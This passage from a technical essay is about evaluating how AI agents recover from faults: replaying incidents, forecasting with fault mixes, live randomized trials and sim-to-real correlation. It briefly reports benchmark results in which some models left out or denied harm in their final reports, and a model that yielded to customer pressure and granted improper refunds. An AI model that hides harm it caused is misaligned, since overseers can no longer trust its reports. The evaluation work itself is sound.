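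During recovery training, the prompt included a warning that the agent's previous attempt had failed and that the environment had not been reset. Agents in production get no such warning. A replay that measures recovery should omit the warning, or also give it to agents that take over an undamaged environment to see whether they start repairing things that work.

### Which failures a log contains

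Some incidents depend partly on chance. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures in systems where several agents work together on web tasks. With the model's randomness setting at zero throughout, rerunning the same system from the start produced the same failure in 68% of runs. This rose to 81% when they replayed the recorded steps up to a chosen point and then let the system continue.

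Replaying only the incidents that an old agent failed can make a new agent look better than it is. Suppose the old agent mishandles 10% of timeouts at random, and the log contains only those cases. On a second attempt at each, the old agent would succeed about 90% of the time. A new agent that is no better would also score about 90%, and would seem to have fixed nine incidents out of ten. The old agent therefore has to take the same test. To measure transfer, both the fault-trained agent and its control should attempt every incident several times.

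Logs also miss failures that nobody noticed, and agents' own reports are a poor way to find them. In 77 of its 136 harmful runs in ROGUE-AI, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 18 of 49. Auditing a random sample of runs that seemed fine works better. Suppose the shop has 10,000 runs, of which 40 led to complaints, and an audit of 500 of the others finds five hidden failures. That suggests about 100 hidden failures overall, with a 95% interval from roughly 33 to 231. The complaints would then cover less than a third of all failures. In a replay test meant to represent all failures, each audited failure should count about 20 times as much as a complaint.

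New agents may also make different mistakes from the ones older agents made. The 23 incidents that only older or weaker models reproduced include a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer of $441,000, which Llama-3.1-8B repeated. A new agent deserves little credit for avoiding a mistake that other current agents no longer make, and the log cannot yet include its own new mistakes. Xie and colleagues address this problem in training by keeping a queue of failures, using the newest first and discarding the oldest. Test sets also need newer incidents to replace old ones, ideally from a small trial of the new agent.

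Near-duplicates make a log look larger than it is. The database move might produce 300 complaints that all have one cause. Even if 300 complaints came from 12 separate incidents, with 25 each, they would contain much less information than 300 independent cases. With a correlation of 0.8 between results within an incident, the effective number is

300 / (1 + 24 × 0.8) ≈ 15.

Liu and Lu's 71 failed runs in AppWorld are similarly dependent, because they come from only 32 task families. Confidence intervals should therefore use the incident as the unit, just as they should use the task when one task is run repeatedly.

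### Splitting by date and incident

An incident log can supply both training faults and test faults, but a random split would put complaints from the same database move on both sides. The split should follow four rules:

1. Group all records with the same cause, even if the customers and error messages differ.
2. Date each group by when its fault began.
3. Set the cutoff after everything that shaped the agent, including its pretraining data, fault training, stored hints and choice of checkpoint.
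4. Test only on groups that began after the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 1 July and the database move began on 28 June. Complaints that arrive in July because the warehouse takes two days to notice the refunds still belong to the June group and stay out of the test. A model may also recognize public incidents, which is worth checking. Wang and colleagues gave three models the opening of each replication, and the models named the right incident in only 12 of 108 cases.

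Incidents in the personal-assistant system stayed hidden for up to 60 days, so a log that ends yesterday will underrepresent silent faults. The shop could wait two months before using July's incidents, but this would delay the test and make the old agent's failures slightly more out of date.

If the shop moves its database again in September and the same fault returns, the new incident belongs in the June group and cannot count as unseen. But faults recur in production, and handling them matters to customers even if the agent has trained on them. The developer should therefore score recurring incidents separately, and include them in proportion to their frequency when estimating overall success.

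## How well can test results predict production failures?

An incident log records how often each type of fault occurs, so a developer can use it to turn test results into a forecast. Let P_k be the share of production faults that belong to type k, and r_k the agent's success rate on that type in tests. The forecast success rate over all faults is

R = Σ P_k r_k.

The table applies this to the invented fault mixes for the shop, with equally invented success rates.

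| Fault type | Training | Production | Success rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Rate limit | 30% | 10% | 95% |
| Garbled reply | 30% | 0% | 95% |
| Old status | 0% | 35% | 60% |
| Refund rule changed without notice | 0% | 25% | 50% |

The same agent succeeds on 93% of faults in the training mix and 70% in the production mix. To forecast transfer, the developer takes the difference in success rate between the fault-trained agent and its control on each fault type, and weights it by that type's share of the production log. With 100 test runs per type and 300 independent incidents in the log, the standard error of the 70% is about 2.5 points. That error does not account for incidents missing from the log. For example, old statuses that nobody noticed were never logged, so they get too little weight and the forecast is too high.

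### When the weights are right and the forecast is wrong

The formula uses one success rate for each fault type, but cases within a type can differ. The retrying agent, for example, succeeds after every timeout in training but after only 60% of those in production. Since timeouts are 30% of the faults, this alone would make its forecast 12 points too high. Splitting timeouts by what happened to the request would solve the problem, but each kind would need its own test runs, and the log would have to record which kind occurred.

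Faults also interact. Suppose a third of timeouts happen during database moves, when the checking agent's lookup returns an old status and the agent succeeds in 10% of cases instead of 90%. If the timeouts during moves are a tenth of all faults, overall success falls from 70% to 62%. Tests that inject one fault at a time would miss this drop. The developer can search the log for common combinations and test each as its own fault type.

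### Faults that nobody has logged yet

Some future incidents will belong to types that are not in the log at all. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, gives their share as

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of incidents).

Suppose the shop divides its faults more finely than in the table, and 18 types appear exactly once among 300 incidents. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is then 18/300, or 6%. If we remove one incident from the log, the other 299 will lack its type only if that type appeared once, which is true of 18 of the 300 incidents. The share of incidents that would have been new to the rest of the log is a reasonable guess at the chance that the next one will be new.

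If the agent succeeds on 70% of known types, weighted by frequency, its overall success rate lies between

0.94 × 70% = 65.8% and 0.94 × 70% + 6% = 71.8%,

depending on whether it fails on all the new types or succeeds on all of them. A leave-one-type-out test can narrow this range. If the agent succeeds on half the cases of types left out of its training, the forecast is 68.8%.

If ten other types appeared exactly twice, the 6% estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the share of new types could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. At 10%, the range for overall success widens to 63–73%.

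The estimate assumes that incidents are independent draws from a stable mix. The shop therefore has to count incidents rather than complaints. If every incident led to 25 complaints, no type would appear exactly once among them and the estimate would be zero. Changing the payment provider would make the mix unstable, since it can introduce faults that could not have occurred before. The shop can check the method by making an estimate from the log through June and comparing it with the share of July's incidents that were of new types. The result also depends on how finely incidents are classified, since broader types leave fewer that could be new.

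### Problems with the scores themselves

Weighting cannot correct a test score that is already wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline and reports errors in 25 of its 50 simulated customer-service tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had database or grading errors.

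The score was the chance that an agent completes a task five times out of five. It averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so it must have been under 2% on the rest. Removing the flawed tasks was bound to raise the average somewhat, because the search for them began with tasks that almost every agent failed. But Kirgis and colleagues also checked each task by hand, so most of the correction is probably justified. Flawed tasks like these also hide part of the benefit of training. If half the tasks are impossible to pass, a gain of 10 points on the others raises the overall average by only 5.

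Even on sound tasks, a success score can leave out errors that matter in production. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar success scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. That difference would matter a lot to a company whose customers often argue. Similarly, two shop agents with equal success under faults could differ widely in how many double refunds they issue, so the forecast should cover costly errors separately.

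A more ambitious proposal is to predict recovery with a formula. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, who also worked on *PALADIN*, combine an agent's success rate RR and its normalized token cost C into an efficiency score:

ES = RR / (1 + 0.5C).

They then predict the agent's *regret*, meaning its extra loss from failed steps and token use compared with the best available way of recovering. With their settings, the predicted regret is 10 × (1 − ES), where ES is the efficiency score. Their own recovery system has an efficiency score of 0.814, which gives a predicted regret of 1.86, and the observed value was 1.87. Across five systems, the error was at most 5%.

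These results do not show that a test predicts performance in production, because the efficiency score and the observed regret come from the same runs. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measure regret against the best system they evaluated, so that system should have a regret of zero, but the lowest value they report is 1.87. Either the published table omits the best system or they calculated regret in some other way.

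The formula was tested on three live services, for weather, travel and financial data, with 50 to 100 runs each. More efficient systems again had lower regret, and the predictions were slightly too low. These results are described only in words, so readers can't tell how large the errors were. It is plausible that the predictions would be too low, because the formula assumes that faults keep the same distribution over time. When a live service changes its data format, losses rise while an efficiency score measured beforehand stays the same.

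### What better recovery is worth in the field

Faults affect only some tasks, so a large improvement in recovery can make a small difference to the overall failure rate. Suppose 5% of the shop's tasks involve a fault and the agent succeeds on 70% of those. Faults then cause 1.5% of all tasks to fail. If another 2.5% fail for other reasons, the overall failure rate is 4%. Raising success under faults from 70% to 90% lowers it to 3%.

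To detect that fall in a live comparison, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size, the number of tasks in each group has to be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.04 × 0.96 + 0.03 × 0.97] / (0.04 − 0.03)² ≈ 5,300.

The shop could manage with far fewer tasks if it counted only those with a fault. Telling 70% from 90% takes about 60 faulted tasks per group, and about 1,200 ordinary tasks would include that many. But the comparison is fair only if both agents face the same faults. An agent that makes more calls will hit more rate limits, and some of these might be easy to recover from. The shop should therefore identify faulted tasks from something the agent cannot influence, such as the payment company's record of its outages.

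Both calculations also treat tasks as independent. A busy shop might collect 5,300 tasks per group in a week, but those tasks would cover only that week's incidents. If the week had one long outage, the result would mostly reflect how the two agents handled it.

### Three ways to test on live tasks

The safest design is to run the new agent alongside the old one on the same customer messages, but let only the old agent's replies and cancellations take effect. The new agent can still look up real orders, so this design works well for measuring false alarms and responses to outdated statuses. It can't measure how the new agent recovers from a failed cancellation, because that agent never sends cancellations. Once the two agents choose different actions, the customer's next message responds to something the new agent didn't say. The extra lookups can also push the shop over a rate limit and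 cause faults for the old agent.

Random assignment solves most of these problems. The shop randomly assigns each customer to one of the agents, and that agent actually handles the task. Assigning customers is better than assigning tasks, because someone who complains about a refund should return to the agent that issued it. Both groups have to run at the same time so that they face the same outages. To measure transfer, the shop has to compare the agent trained on injected faults with the control rather than the old agent, which may also differ in its base model, prompt or tools.

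A staged release limits the damage from a bad agent. The shop might give the new agent 1% of customers, then 10%, then all of them, and stop if failures exceed a limit set in advance. The early stages can catch common problems but not rare ones. If the agent issues no double refunds in its first 500 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If the shop only compares failures before and after the release, it may mistake the effect of a quiet month for an improvement in the agent. It can avoid this by keeping some randomly chosen customers on the old agent until the end and comparing the two groups over the same period.

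If the shop tests for a difference at the 5% level ten times as the data come in, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. It should either wait for the planned number of tasks or use a stricter threshold for the early checks.

### A field trial with recovery examples in training

None of the main training studies (*Bench2Robust*, *PALADIN* and *Learning to Act under Noise*) tested a fault-trained agent and its control on randomly assigned live tasks. A customer-support trial by Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), reported in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, comes closer. They built an agent at the company T-Tech that answers questions about a bank's referral bonuses. It can look up records but cannot change them, so it cannot cause errors like a double refund.

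One version of the agent was fine-tuned on GPT-5.5's runs. In roughly 5–7% of cases during development, this kind of agent repeated a lookup that had returned nothing. A guard in the program around the model blocks the third identical call and returns a short hint. The agent often ignored the hint, so the researchers wrote training examples containing the guard's exact message. They took runs in which a lookup returned nothing, inserted two more identical calls, and added the guard's reply to the last one. They excluded the inserted calls from the training loss so that the agent would learn to respond to the guard without learning to repeat lookups.

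Using the exact message is sensible here because the company controls the guard, so the message is the same in production as in training. An agent that only memorizes it will still do the right thing until somebody rewrites the guard. Using the exact message would be a weakness in a test of general recovery.

Stoianov and colleagues compared training an agent to leave the referral conversation with training it to carry on with the task. When recovery examples made up 5% of the training data, an automatic judge found unsupported or rule-breaking statements in 19.5% of answers from the agent trained to leave and 23.4% from the one trained to carry on. The agent trained to leave did so slightly less often in testing than the other agent (15.2% against 16.9%), so there is no sign that the examples taught it to give up too early. But the researchers had no matching agent trained without recovery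 examples, and they do not report how often the trained agents still looped, so we can't tell from their results whether the examples worked.

The live trial lasted nine days and randomly divided 19,118 customers among five systems. The fine-tuned agent, whose training included the recovery examples, closed 82.2% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's older scripted bot. This difference reflects the whole new system, and a sixth group, served by an agent trained without the recovery examples, would have isolated their effect. Each group in the trial had about 3,800 customers, which is large enough to detect a fall in looping from 6% to 3%, since that takes about 750 per group.

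The company later released a different agent, trained without those examples, by reinforcement learning directly from the original model. In a second randomized test, over eight days and with about 17,600 conversations per group, this agent raised the share of conversations closed without an operator from 63.3% to 80.8%. Handovers due to technical failures fell from 1.7% to 0.6%, and the share of customers who came back within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Fault training cannot explain the drop in technical failures. No operational incidents were recorded during the five weeks of monitoring that followed, so the monitoring provides little evidence of how the agent would cope with an outage.

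### Do gains in simulation track gains in the field?

One field test can show whether a particular agent is better. To find out whether the simulation predicts field results in general, a developer has to test several agents both in simulation and in the field and see whether the results agree. Robotics researchers have done this for years. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation agents in a real room and in a 3D-scanned copy of it, with the same obstacles, starting points and goals. They calculated the correlation between simulated and real results across the agents. A correlation of 1 means that the nine agents' real results, plotted against their simulated results, lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.

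The correlation between success rates in simulation and in reality was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents did extremely well in simulation, while their real success varied widely. The main cause was that the agents had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls in simulation, whereas a real robot stops when it hits one. When the researchers turned sliding off in the test, the correlation rose to 0.844. A fault injector that makes every retry safe has the same kind of flaw, because agents can learn to rely on retries that may be unsafe in production.

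The improved figure is probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the simulator settings that gave the best correlation on the same nine agents. The 95% interval is also wide, from about 0.41 to 0.97, because there were so few agents.

Later simulators vary in how well they predict real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with 752 real attempts at picking up objects, but it includes fewer real attempts at opening and closing things, and those results are less certain. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation is 0.96 for general manipulation tasks and 0.74 for all tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five robot-control models in three simulators, with changes to the lighting, layout, instructions and objects. Average rank correlations with real trials ranged from 0.40 to 0.70. One simulator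 ranked the five models in the same order as the real trials when the instructions changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the visual conditions changed. A fault simulator could likewise be reliable for rate limits but useless for old statuses, so it needs a separate check for each type of fault.

A high correlation between success rates doesn't show that the simulation can measure the benefit of fault training. The table gives invented results for three base models, each with a control and a fault-trained version.

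| Base model | Simulation: control → fault-trained | Field: control → fault-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% → 55% (+15) | 50% → 51% (+1) |
| Medium | 60% → 72% (+12) | 68% → 70% (+2) |
| Large | 80% → 85% (+5) | 84% → 88% (+4) |

Across the six agents, the correlation between simulated and field success is 0.95, because larger models do better in both settings. But the model with the largest gain over the control in simulation has the smallest gain in the field. The developer should therefore correlate the simulated gains with the field gains, and also compare their sizes, since a simulation could rank the gains correctly and still overstate each one fivefold.

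Four systems in the customer-support trial had both offline and live results, which allows a small comparison of this kind for language-model agents, though only of success and not of gains.

| Agent | Offline: answers with unsupported or rule-breaking statements | Offline: customer's need addressed | Live: closed without an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% | 85.2% |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-5.5's runs | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% |
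| Reinforcement learning, rewarded for operators' style | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, final version | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% |

Agents with fewer bad answers tended to close more conversations, with a correlation of −0.69. But with only four agents, the 95% interval runs from −0.99 to +0.80, so even the direction is uncertain. The comparison between the last two rows is more informative. An offline judge that assessed replies for the content and style of a good operator's reply preferred the style-trained agent in 74.2% of decided comparisons, but in the live trial that agent's closure rate was 5.8 percentage points lower than the final version's. Stoianov and colleagues had checked this judge against human preferences, but people's preferences between two replies predicted poorly which agent would need less help.

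### Artificial and real bugs

Similarly, software testers often judge a set of tests by how many artificial bugs it catches, and hope that it will catch real bugs too. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared about 230,000 artificial bugs, each a small change to the code, with 357 real ones from five open-source programs. Of the real bugs, 73% were *coupled* to artificial bugs, which means that a test that catches the artificial bugs also catches the real one. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of artificial bug to be coupled. The remaining 17% were not coupled to any, which Just and colleagues treat as a limit of the method.

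The result is encouraging for fault injection, but the real bugs were a favourable sample. The researchers began with 1,179 fixes and kept only those whose bug they could reproduce and separate from other changes. This would often have excluded bugs that appear only under particular timing or load, which resemble many production incidents. Later findings have been mixed. An analysis of almost 15 million artificial bugs again found them coupled to real, high-priority ones. Under a stricter definition of coupling, only 51% of real bugs were strongly coupled to an artificial one, and about 10% of artificial bugs were strongly coupled to a real one.

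The shop could measure coupling by running ten versions of its agent on both injected faults and replayed incidents. An injected fault would predict an incident if every version that handles the fault also handles the incident. The developer could use incidents without a match to see what the injector lacks. But with only ten versions, some matches will be accidental. If each version has an even chance of passing any test, an unrelated fault has a 5.6% chance of appearing to predict a given incident, so 100 such faults would produce five or six false matches per incident on average. The shop would have to confirm each match on new versions before relying on it.
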